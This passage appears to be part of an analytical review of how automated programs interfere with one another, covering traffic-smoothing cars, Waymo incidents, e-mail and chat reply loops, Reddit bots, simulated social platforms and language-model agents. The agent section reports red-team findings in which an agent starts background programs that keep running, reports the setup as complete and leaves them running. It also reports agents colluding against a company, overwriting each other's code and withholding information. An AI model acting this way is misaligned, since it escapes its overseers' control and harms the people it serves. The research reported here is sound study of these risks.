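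*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a central program, the Speed Planner, gathered traffic data and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. A second program in the car then determined how to drive, using that target and data about the car ahead. The fleet consisted of three models, from Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota. On some of them, the researchers couldn't read the radar or control acceleration directly, so the program adjusted the settings of the car's own cruise control instead.

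The Speed Planner's commercial traffic data arrived about three minutes late, and sometimes as much as ten. Stop-and-go waves move backwards along a road at roughly 15 km/h, so in three minutes a wave travels about 750 metres. A controlled car that relied on this data alone might slow down for a wave that had already passed it. The controlled cars reported their own speeds every second, and the planner used these reports to correct for the delay.

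*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect on traffic of one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4, during the morning rush hour on 16 November. The car's program calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first kept the car slow enough to stop safely if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. The second moved it towards a target speed, and the third responded to a prediction of what the car ahead would do. Cameras along the road tracked every vehicle, so the researchers could compare the traffic in front of the controlled car with the traffic behind it.

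Over the 1.4 km behind the car, the variance of speed was 50% lower than in front of it. The effect was strongest between 200 and 400 metres back, and oscillations had started to reappear by about 600 metres. Hayat and colleagues compare this favourably with the ring road, since 600 metres is more than twice the length of the track. But the percentage reductions are not directly comparable, because Stern and colleagues used the standard deviation, and variance is its square. A 50% fall in variance is a fall of about 29% in standard deviation. FollowerStopper reduced variance on the ring by about 96%.

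The motorway comparison is also less controlled. The traffic behind the car reached each point on the road later than the traffic in front, and a wave can fade by itself in the meantime. The other lanes looked less smooth, which makes this explanation less likely, but the evidence comes from one car on one morning. Drivers on I-24 could also change lanes, unlike those on the ring.

Those drivers may be the biggest practical obstacle. A steady car needs room for its gap to grow, but INFORMS (2023), an association for operations research, notes that the gaps could anger other drivers or let them cut in. It adds that the trial was partly meant to check whether people would find the cars' behaviour "socially unacceptable". This is probably the best support for Yasseri's point about culture, because whether a 30-metre gap lasts depends on what nearby drivers consider normal, which may differ between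 countries.

If each car in slow traffic takes up about 20 metres of lane, the 600 metres behind a controlled car hold about 30 others, so roughly one car in 30, or about 3%, would have to be controlled to keep the whole lane smooth. The researchers had expected their cars to make up between 1% and 3% of the traffic.

Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) quotes Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the project, as saying that the vehicles "will not eliminate congestion" but will make journeys steadier and save fuel. This seems a fair description of what such cars could achieve. If there are more cars than a road can carry, they will queue however smoothly they drive.

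### Horns in a car park

Cruise-control systems come from many manufacturers, but a robotaxi company runs its whole fleet on the same software. In the summer of 2024, people living beside a car park in San Francisco complained that Waymo's driverless cars were honking at each other there, sometimes at four in the morning.

Waymo said it had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, to prevent low-speed collisions. This worked well on the street, but the company hadn't expected so much honking in its own car parks, where many of its cars were manoeuvring in a small space. It changed the software to keep the cars quiet.

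The honking was an interaction between cars, since a car alone in the car park would have had nothing to honk at. By Waymo's account, each car honked because another car moved towards it, not because another car honked, so there was no feedback loop. If Waymo had programmed its cars to honk back, two of them could have kept each other honking, like the servers that answer an error with an error.

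The rules didn't conflict either, because every car had the same rule and each could have parked without breaking it. The problem arose because the designers had thought about a Waymo car among other people's cars but not among other Waymo cars. They could have foreseen it, since they knew where their cars went at night. It was also easy to fix because one company owned every car involved and could update them all, whereas the owners of two Wikipedia bots have to find each other and agree.

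### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco without electricity and many junctions without working traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the street, some in the middle of junctions, and added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to the company, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, a check Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting for a reply.

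A backlog like this grows quickly. Suppose, as an illustration, that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 60. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an answer that takes a few seconds to give. The programs that manage Amazon's servers had a similar problem in October 2025.

The disruption during the power cut was therefore mainly a failure of a shared support service. The cars were all waiting in the same queue, where every request made the others wait longer, so they did not need to react to each other for the disruption to happen. A stopped car may also have blocked another, which then had to ask for help itself, creating a feedback loop, but Waymo's explanation doesn't establish whether or how often this happened. Waymo also has an interest in showing that its cars could handle the junctions themselves.

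A single car would probably have got its answer almost immediately, so testing one car at a dark junction would not have revealed the problem. But anyone planning for a large power cut could have concluded from an earlier incident that many cars might need remote help at once. In August 2023, about ten cars run by Cruise, a rival company, stopped and blocked streets in the city's North Beach district. Cruise blamed a mobile network that was busy with a nearby music festival.

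Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This would reduce the number of requests to staff, which should help more than hiring enough people for an outage that happens once in several years. It would also remove a human check from some decisions, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge such junctions well.

A California law that applies from July 2026 deals with part of the problem. Police can issue a company with a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also send the company a message marking out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. In a power cut, such a message would keep more cars from driving into the affected area and joining the queue for help. But the cars already inside would still have to get out, and if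 they all set off at once across junctions without working traffic lights, they could send the burst of requests for help that the company needs to avoid.

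## Social media: automated accounts, moderators and reply loops

Tsvetkova and colleagues thought their Wikipedia study mattered for three fields, including social media, although they noted that hostile bots on social media often hide and cooperate. Yasseri named Twitter's propaganda bots when an interviewer asked what other systems the team could have studied.

Unintended consequences are more likely when automated accounts interact with somebody else's program, such as a moderation bot or the ranking system that chooses which posts each user sees. By contrast, if a hundred fake accounts praise the same politician and repost each other, they are doing what their owner intended.

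The 2017 paper opens with a more innocent example from 2011, when two PhD students at Cornell University connected two chatbots. Within a minute and a half, the chatbots were arguing about God and about whether they were robots. The paper calls this the first conversation between two simple artificial intelligence agents, but the chatbots ELIZA and PARRY had talked over an early computer network in 1972. If both programs answer every message, a conversation like this can continue until somebody disconnects one of them.

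### Reply loops

Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text chat system, has had a rule against such loops since the early 1990s. The two main ways to send someone text on IRC are an ordinary message and a "notice". Oikarinen and Reed (1993), in *Internet Relay Chat Protocol*, banned automatic replies to notices, and Kalt (2000) kept the ban in a revised version, *RFC 2812*. Even a server may not answer a notice with an error message. A bot that sends all its answers as notices can therefore talk to people without setting off another bot. Church (2003), in *NewsServ*, quotes the original explanation that bots use notices "lest they end up in a loop with another automaton".

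The rule doesn't require bots to use notices, so two bots that answer ordinary messages with ordinary messages can still loop. Some chat software enforces the ban. According to *on_notice*, a documentation page for the IRC program EPIC, trying to send an automated message in response to a notice produces an error.

E-mail has no separate message type for automatic replies, so they need a label. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the internet standard known as RFC 3834, recommends that an automatic reply carry an Auto-Submitted field with the value "auto-replied". A program should not answer any message in which this field has a value other than "no". An out-of-office program should also not send the same notice to the same person more than once every several days (seven by default).

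Suppose Ann e-mails Ben just before she goes on holiday, and Ben is already away. Both have programs that send out-of-office notices. Without any rules, this happens:

1. Ben's program answers Ann's message with a notice.
2. Ann's program answers Ben's notice with a notice of its own.
3. Ben's program answers that notice, and the exchange repeats.

If each reply takes five seconds, the two programs send 17,280 messages a day. The rules end the exchange at different points:

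| Rules the programs follow | Where the exchange ends | Messages, including Ann's |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | It doesn't | No limit |
| Both programs use and check the label | Ann's program sees the label on Ben's notice | 2 |
| Both programs use only the weekly limit | Ben's program has already answered Ann this week | 3 |
| Ann's program follows both rules, Ben's neither | Ann's program has already answered Ben this week | 4 |

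The label works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it. The weekly limit is a useful backup against old or badly written software because only one program needs to have it.

Moore also wants to prevent "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message triggers several more and each of those does the same. Suppose three members of a mailing list are away and their programs reply to the whole list. One message from a person triggers three notices. Each notice triggers replies from the other two programs, so the number of notices doubles every round (a loop gain of two) and reaches 1,536 in the tenth. Moore recommends sending each automatic response to only one recipient. Under his standard, out-of-office programs should also not reply unless the message names their owner's address, which a message to a list normally doesn't.

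The standard does not cover chat, so chat services made their own rules. According to the *Bots FAQ* of the messaging service Telegram, bots could not see other bots' messages, whatever their settings, because they might get stuck in loops. In May 2026 the company announced in *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles* that bots could now respond to each other.

Developers have to switch on bot-to-bot messaging in Telegram. In a private chat both bots need it, but in a group one is enough. Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication* explains that a bot in a group then receives messages from other bots that contain a command addressed to it or reply directly to one of its messages. This may stop some loops from starting, but it won't end one, because the messages in a reply loop are direct replies and still get through. The company therefore tells developers to discard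 repeated messages, limit how fast their bots answer, and set a maximum length and duration for each exchange. If each bot may answer another only ten times, a loop between two bots ends after about 20 messages.

The group rule also appears to let a bot that has the feature enabled contact a bot that doesn't. The second bot's developer may have written it under the old ban and had no reason to guard against loops.

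Some bots still ignore commands from other bots by default. One is Rose, a moderation bot on Telegram. According to its *Bot To Bot* instructions, a group can also set Rose to accept commands from all bots or only from those that are group administrators. Ignoring other bots prevents loops but also useful cooperation, so it makes sense that Rose lets each group choose.

### Moderators and posting bots on Reddit

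Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators, who use bots for routine work. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), a study of 126 subreddits, counted 25,812 moderation actions a day and found that bots carried out 73% of them. Of the bots' actions, 38% removed posts or comments, and 56% dealt with comment threads, for example by pinning a comment to the top. All but eight of the subreddits used bots to remove material.

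Mathbot and FrescoBot could each restore their own version of a link on Wikipedia. Such a fight is harder on Reddit, where an ordinary bot can't restore a comment that a moderation bot has removed, although it can post the comment again. Reddit has in effect ranked the two programs, like the features in Zave's telephone exchange.

In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026), Sun, Gaskin, Tsvetkova and colleagues studied the site's bots more broadly. They took their list from two projects that collect votes from Reddit users, who reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to accounts they believe are automated. They kept the 3,389 bots with at least ten votes and collected their posts from a Reddit archive.

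They sorted the bots into 18 types by features such as timing, vocabulary, subject and the range of subreddits they posted in. The types are not sharply separated. Their average score on the silhouette test, which the 2017 study also used, is 0.245 on a scale from −1 to 1. Like that study's four groups, they seem more like useful descriptions than naturally distinct categories.

The number of active bots on Reddit peaked during the Covid-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before the site started charging for access to its programming interface. Meanwhile, much of the activity shifted to AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, which removes posts or replies to them according to rules that each subreddit's moderators set. AutoModerator has commented more than 600 million times since July 2015, or very roughly 150,000 times a day, and is now about ten times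 as active as all the other bots combined.

One official program should reduce clashes between moderation bots, since a subreddit's moderators can see all its rules in one place. But Sun and colleagues warn that a single system may be more vulnerable to outages and attacks than many independent bots. Amazon's three Enactors had a similar weakness because they all ran the same code.

Whether Reddit's bots often get stuck replying to each other is much less clear. Sun and colleagues measured only how often two bots could have met. For each subreddit, they took the smaller of the two bots' numbers of posts, then added up the results:

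wᵢⱼ = Σₛ min(wᵢₛ, wⱼₛ)

Here wᵢₛ is the number of posts that bot *i* made in subreddit *s* in a year. If one bot posts 500 times in a gaming subreddit and 10 times in a music one, and another posts 20 and 300 times, the result is 20 + 10 = 30. This number does not measure how often the bots replied to each other, and they may never have done so. The researchers left direct replies for future work, so Reddit still lacks a study like those of Wikipedia's reverts.

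Around 2021, several subreddits consisted of bots that were meant to talk to each other, using GPT-2, an early language model, to imitate Reddit users. By 2024 most of these communities had largely dissolved, and the only one that had grown also included people.

Bots can influence people who know they are dealing with a bot. Tsvetkova and Yasseri's 2024 review, *A new sociology of humans and machines*, reports that Reddit users who reply to joke bots copy the mood and words of the bots' posts, even though they know a simple script wrote the posts.

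### How reliably researchers find bots

The Reddit list is probably reliable about the bots it includes, because ten people had voted on each one, but it is a poor guide to covert bots. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that hostile accounts may disappear before they collect ten votes, and that users may no longer recognise bots that run on newer language models. The fall in the number of known bots therefore doesn't prove that Reddit has become less automated.

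*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) identified bots by using a published list, searching moderators' account names for "bot" and checking the results by hand. A name search alone would have missed AutoModerator, the most active bot on the site.

The uncertainty is greater on X, formerly Twitter. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite an estimate that bots wrote 24% of all tweets in 2009, based on a finding that bots wrote 32% of the tweets by the most active users. The two figures are consistent if those users wrote three-quarters of all tweets and bots wrote none of the rest, so the estimate is rough.

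Two studies from 2018 give different impressions of how bots affected the spread of misinformation on Twitter. Chengcheng Shao and colleagues examined 14 million tweets that linked to 400,000 articles, and found that bots were especially active in spreading articles from unreliable sources just after publication. The bots also mentioned users with many followers, presumably so that those users would repost the articles, which could bring them more attention than the bots could alone. But Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues, who followed about 126,000 true and false stories, found that bots sped up both kinds equally. They concluded that false stories spread further mainly because people shared them.

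The findings are compatible, since bots can promote unreliable articles early on without being the main reason falsehoods spread. But both teams used versions of the same detector, now called Botometer, which estimates how likely an account is to be a bot from its behaviour. In 2020 Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested it on accounts they already knew to be bots or people, and found that it misclassified people as bots and bots as people even at cautious settings.

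A fairly accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if bots are rare. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the people. It flags 4,500 bots and 4,750 people. A researcher who treated all the flagged accounts as bots would be studying a group that was more than half human.

### A platform of simulated users

If people do most of the spreading, removing every bot would leave many of social media's problems in place. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used a simulation to examine how far those problems come from a platform's basic design.

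The simulation had 500 users, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Their profiles, based on a US election survey, included age, income, religion and political views. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five widely reposted ones from other accounts.

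The users soon divided by party. To measure this, the researchers compared the number of follow links between parties, *E*, with the number within them, *I*:

E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index is −1 if everybody follows only members of their own party, and 0 if half of the links cross between parties. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92% of links were within a party.

Attention was also very unequal. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. Users with more extreme views had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so extremity accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

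Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to a feedback loop. A repost shows a user's writing to strangers, and some of them follow that user. The user's next post reaches a larger audience and is likely to get more reposts. Users also prefer to repost and follow their own side, so the loop builds a separate audience for each party.

Half of each user's feed favoured posts with many reposts, which is a simple form of ranking, although the paper describes all this as happening without recommendation algorithms. The version that showed posts from strangers newest first is a better test. In that version, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, while the average user still had about seven. The division between parties did not shrink. This suggests that ranking causes much of the concentration of attention in this model, but that users separate by party even without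 it.

The researchers tested six changes in all, each on its own:

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user (203 without any change) | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Extreme users gained more influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable effect on division or on extreme users' influence |
| Show more posts from the other party | 188 | Little effect |
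| Favour posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | 168 | Extreme users lost influence; slightly less division; attention slightly more concentrated overall |
| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | More reposting and following |
| Hide users' biographies | 192 | Little effect |

Favouring empathy and reasoning reduced division the most, moving the index from −0.84 to −0.74. But one of the five runs without any change also scored −0.74, so the improvement is modest. The researchers made each change stronger than a real platform probably would, so they treat the effects as upper limits. Combining changes might still reduce division further.

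### Objections to simulated users

Language models are not people, so the simulated users may not behave like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the models may carry social biases and that their decisions are hard to explain. A model told to play a Republican may act out a stereotype and follow other Republicans more consistently than a real one would. Adding more users wouldn't average out this error, because they all run on the same model. The results were broadly similar with two other language models, which makes them more credible, but those models may have learned the same stereotypes from similar texts.

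The simulated users also couldn't get bored and leave, and an experiment with real users suggests that this matters. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy material, but over three months their political attitudes didn't change significantly. Everybody else kept the ranked feed, though, so the experiment shows only the effect of switching individual users, while the simulation switched everybody.

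*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) offers some support for the method. The researchers showed real posts from X to 13,835 model-driven users over 20 simulated steps and tried three ways to interest them in verified news. Moving news higher in the feed worked better than adding more of it or having celebrities recommend it. The researchers could compare only the effect of adding more news with a similar study of people. The effect was in the same direction in both studies and of similar size relative to the amount of news added.

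This is encouraging for short-term reactions to a changed feed, but it is less relevant to Larooij and Törnberg's main result, which depends on thousands of decisions about whom to follow. Their simulation is a good source of hypotheses about that result but weak evidence that it holds on any real platform.

### What platforms could do

Labelling bots works well between programs that cooperate, as the e-mail standard shows. It is less effective at protecting people, since Reddit users copy the tone of accounts they know are bots. Propaganda networks will not label their own accounts, so labels are most useful for bots that cause little trouble.

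Registration makes a bot's owner easy to find. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia, where approved bots have known developers, whom editors contacted to resolve clashes. Reddit has norms for running bots but, according to Tsvetkova and Yasseri's review, no effective limits on covert ones. Sun and colleagues report that Reddit has since tightened its account rules, but it is too early to know how well this works.

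Rate limits reduce the damage from a loop but don't end it. Telegram limits a bot to 20 messages a minute in a group, so two bots caught in a loop could still send 57,600 messages a day between them. A limit on each account also does little against a network of accounts, because 1,000 accounts that each post ten times a day produce 10,000 posts without any of them looking unusually busy. Platforms would need to limit groups of accounts that act together, which brings back the problem of identifying them.

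Access to data would help researchers test all these measures. Geiger and Halfaker could challenge the 2017 study within months because anyone can download Wikipedia's edit history. Larooij and Törnberg turned to simulation partly because large platforms have restricted researchers' access to their data. European Union law now requires the largest platforms to share some data with researchers. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

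## Language-model agents: what carries over from simple programs

Pan and colleagues could work out which internet servers would get stuck answering each other because a server usually gives the same kind of reply to the same message. A language model is much less predictable, because it generates each reply from its instructions, the conversation so far and any saved notes, and the same request can produce different replies. Nobody can list all its possible replies, and it contains no rule that an engineer could read and compare with another program's.

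An agent built on a language model can do things its developer never planned. It may recognise that a conversation is repeating itself and end it, which an out-of-office program can't do without a rule for it. But it may also write to an agent it has never dealt with, or start a background program that keeps running after the conversation is over. Cases involving simple programs therefore help less in predicting what two such agents will do. They may still show where to expect trouble, since out-of-date information or a missing stopping rule can cause problems for any program.

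### A conversation that lasted nine days

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents e-mail accounts, file storage and access to the group chat service Discord. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers looked for weaknesses in the agents to learn which failures were possible, not how often they happened.

At one point two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other, and their alarmed owner shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The team then tried to create a real loop, using agents called Ash and Flux:

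| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Ash should keep checking for changed files until nothing has changed | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| Ash should write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file goes out of date | Ash started two background programs with no stopping rule and reported that the setup was complete |
| Ash should compare notes with Flux | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes |
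| Ash and Flux should answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question | The exchange lasted at least nine days |

The last instruction is a fixed reply rule, and if both agents follow it, no message can end the exchange. The loop therefore came from the instruction more than from the models. It was also slower than a loop between two out-of-office programs, which can answer each other every few seconds. The agents used about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or fewer than 7,000 a day. But Ash and Flux also designed a procedure for coordinating agents, which no out-of-office program could do.

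The background programs are arguably more worrying, because the researcher's request sounded routine. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that they would waste resources, but then offered to build a larger version and did not stop the two programs already running.

An agent may also recognise a problem but have no means of stopping. In another test, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but answered whenever somebody new addressed it, because it couldn't mute incoming messages. A limit on the number of replies, like the one Telegram recommends, would have stopped it whatever the model wrote. Loops can also form inside a single model. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a number-guessing game in which the model Qwen3 kept reconsidering the same guesses instead of choosing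 one.

The agents' flexibility was also useful. A researcher asked an agent called Doug to teach another, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's method failed on Mira's machine because it had no browser and the website was blocking it. Mira reported the problem, and Doug suggested another address, which worked. A fixed script copied from one machine to the other would have failed. But most of the agents' actions began with a person's request, so the study is weak evidence about what such agents do when people leave them alone.

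### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

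These categories also fit many of the simple programs. Amazon's Enactors had the same goal and miscoordinated. The two Amazon booksellers had different goals and ended up with prices at which neither could sell a book. The pricing software at German petrol stations may have colluded. Ash and Flux are harder to place, since each did what a researcher had told it to do.

The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely:

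- private information
- network effects, through which a small change can spread widely
- selection pressures, which reward harmful behaviour during training or use
- destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, with the 2010 Flash Crash as an example
- difficulty in making believable commitments
- goals or abilities that only the group has
- weak security between agents

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks apply to simpler systems, but expect the worst effects from more capable agents.

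To test miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to follow the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The high failure rate isn't surprising, since the researchers had trained the models to disagree. But the result shows that training can give a model something much like a fixed rule, which can clash with another model's rule, as the naming conventions of different Wikipedia editions did.

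Collusion shows that better cooperation between agents isn't always good for people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 many OpenAI test agents acted together against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wikipedia's bots are a poor guide to this incident, which was not a case of simple rules.

### Two coding agents in one code base

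Programmers now give many requests to coding agents, and two programmers may do so on the same code without knowing about each other. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 tasks around this situation in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In each task, two agents receive one request apiece.

In some tasks, both requests require changes to the same code. For example, one programmer may want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants the option of descending order. If each agent rewrites the sorting line for its own request, the two versions conflict. In the other tasks, the agents write separate pieces of code that have to work together. One agent might write a function that returns a list, while the other writes code that needs a dictionary, a different way of storing data.

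The researchers call the first kind of task contradictory, but its requests aren't opposed like the rules of the heater and the cooler. A single sorting line can meet both, and the researchers kept only tasks for which they had a working joint solution. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 tasks. The table gives the share in which the finished code met both requests:

| Arrangement | Both change the same code | Two pieces must fit |
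|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| At once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| At once, able to exchange messages freely | 20% | 63% |
| At once, told to announce and reconcile each change | 22% | 71% |
| At once, able to exchange messages, knowing both requests and told to solve them together | 56% | 83% |

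Three models that anyone can download showed a similar drop on the same-code tasks, from an average of 60% with one agent to 19% with two working at once.

Many of the failures would not have shown up in tests of each agent's work alone. In 58% of the same-code tasks that Claude agents failed while working at the same time, both halves passed their own tests, but no way of combining them worked. Giving each agent the tests for its own request raised joint success only to 38%, while a single agent with all the tests reached 98%.

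Taking turns helps because the second agent starts from the code that the first one left. Like a lock, however, it can cause long waits. With 100 agents, each might have to wait for 99 others. Messages helped much less, which is surprising because a message to a developer often ended a clash on Wikipedia. Sometimes the agents agreed on a correct design and still failed, because each left the other to combine the code or because they chose different variable names. The last row of the table suggests that each agent mainly lacked a clear account of the other's request and an instruction to treat both requests as its job.

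Agents working in turn also overwrote each other's work more often when they could see who had made each earlier edit, in 30% of handovers compared with 15% when they saw only the current code. They often treated the other agent's edits as failed attempts at their own request. In runs with four turns, agents that could see who had made each edit restored their own overwritten work in 39% of runs, compared with 15% for agents that saw only the code. This looks a lot like a reciprocated revert, although a Wikipedia bot would have followed its rule whether or not it could see the page's history.

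Other problems of simple programs recur in language-model agents. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies coding agents that work from out-of-date information, as the second copy of the bank-transfer program did. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a shared log for coding agents that reveals conflicting edits, repeated work and lock starvation, in which an agent keeps failing to get its turn. One of Amazon's Enactors had the same problem before the 2025 outage. Letting agents claim a task temporarily prevented duplicate work only when they could also see a shared record of the task's state.

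### A shared fishery

Agents with different goals can also ruin a resource they all need. GovSim, a test from 2024, has five copies of a model share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out the arithmetic of its own version. The resource holds at most 100 units, and whatever remains after each round's catch doubles:

next stock = 2 × (stock − total catch), up to 100

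The fish left after each catch double before the next round, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Starting from 100, five agents can take 10 fish each indefinitely. If one of them always takes 11, the total catch is 51, and the stock at the start of each round is 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, so the sixth catch empties the lake. The drop in stock doubles each round, so programs with these fixed catches would always destroy the resource. An agent that understood the danger could stop the decline in the second round by persuading the group to catch 49.

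Many models failed to sustain the shared resource. Hammond and colleagues report that the best of the 15 models in the original study sustained it in only 54% of cases. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. Newer models may well reason better about these consequences, but the agents still have to agree on who gives something up.

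*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested this in a new version of GovSim. After each catch, the five agents discussed possible rules, wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them. A rule could penalise large catches, move fish between agents or remove an agent from the group. Unlike Wikipedia's bots, these agents had a common rule that all of them could read before it took effect.

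The agents readily wrote rules that would have saved the group, including rules to remove members, but almost never passed the removal rules. It is debatable whether this was a failure. In the hardest version, fishing alone can't support all five agents, and the agents raised ethical concerns as they voted. A group of people might vote the same way. The agents had found a solution but were unwilling to remove members to carry it out, which is a different problem from failing to see that the lake would run out of fish.

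### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, except that people are only supposed to read it. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, which listed 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. If those numbers are right, at least 1.3 million of the agents had no posts.

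In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of the agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of each community and enforced them on others. The response to rewards would be a feedback loop if approval of one post changes what an agent posts next. Attention was even more unequal than on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of upvotes.

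It is hard to know how much of this came from the agents themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interactions. But Ash, one of the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study, wrote a Moltbook post because its owner asked for one. Agents register with an API key, a kind of password for programs, and don't have to identify the person who runs them. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that an exposed database revealed millions of these keys. Anyone with a key could presumably have posted as the agent it belonged to.

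*Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more careful and says only that the agents "may operate autonomously". A pattern in Moltbook's posts could come from the models, from their owners' instructions or from people posing as agents, so the site is weak evidence of what agents do to each other unprompted. Still, some interactions seem to have surprised the people involved. After the agent Ash wrote about deleting a confidential e-mail, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

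### Would better models coordinate better?

Hammond and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect miscoordination to decline as models improve. Agents that share a goal and can communicate have no reason to lie, so one can announce its plan and the others can adjust to it. Problems would then remain mainly where agents have no time to communicate, or where communicating would take too many resources or reveal private information. The researchers are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing its own user's interests at other people's expense. For example, an assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later.

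There is some evidence of improvement. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 coding tasks. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Later that year, *Relic* (2026) listed 59% as the best result published before its own for two equal agents. This comparison overstates the newer models' improvement, because the later figure leaves out faulty tasks and those agents could share code as they worked.

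*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that Anthropic's small models cooperated about 40% of the time in the games tested, and its larger models about 70%. But across model generations, cooperation rose in some companies' models and fell in others, and greater capability did not predict whether it rose or fell.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary results from a game in which agents could pay to reward cooperation or punish selfishness. OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem before answering, struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary models cooperated well. The models tested are now old, so this result may not hold for current ones.

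Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested agents that had no conflict of interest. The agents had instructions to help and lost nothing by doing so, yet several capable models withheld information. The researchers automated one side of the communication to find out whether a model was unable to cooperate or was able to but didn't. Explicit procedures roughly doubled the performance of the models that lacked the ability, while small rewards for sharing helped those that had it but withheld information.

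A better model may therefore not be enough, and better organisation can help even with the same model. On 47 CooperBench tasks, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded at 26, while two agents with equal roles succeeded at only 13. With *Relic*'s way of organising their work, two agents running the same model succeeded at 28. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that two agents are better than one. Organisation can also create new weaknesses. A later report from CooperBench (2026) found that a lead agent could repair most clashes between its partner's code and its own, but became a single point of failure.

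## What the cases share and where they differ

The programs in these cases interfered with each other over very different time scales and caused very different amounts of harm. In the table, "overload" means that many programs together demanded more of one service than it could handle. None of the three mechanisms quite covers this.

| Shared system | Rules involved | Mechanism | Time scale | Harm | Who noticed | What stopped it |
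|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's mathematics lists | Shorten a link; write it in full | Opposed rules | 41 reverts in two and a half years | None that readers could see | Somebody on a discussion page | The developer's fix |
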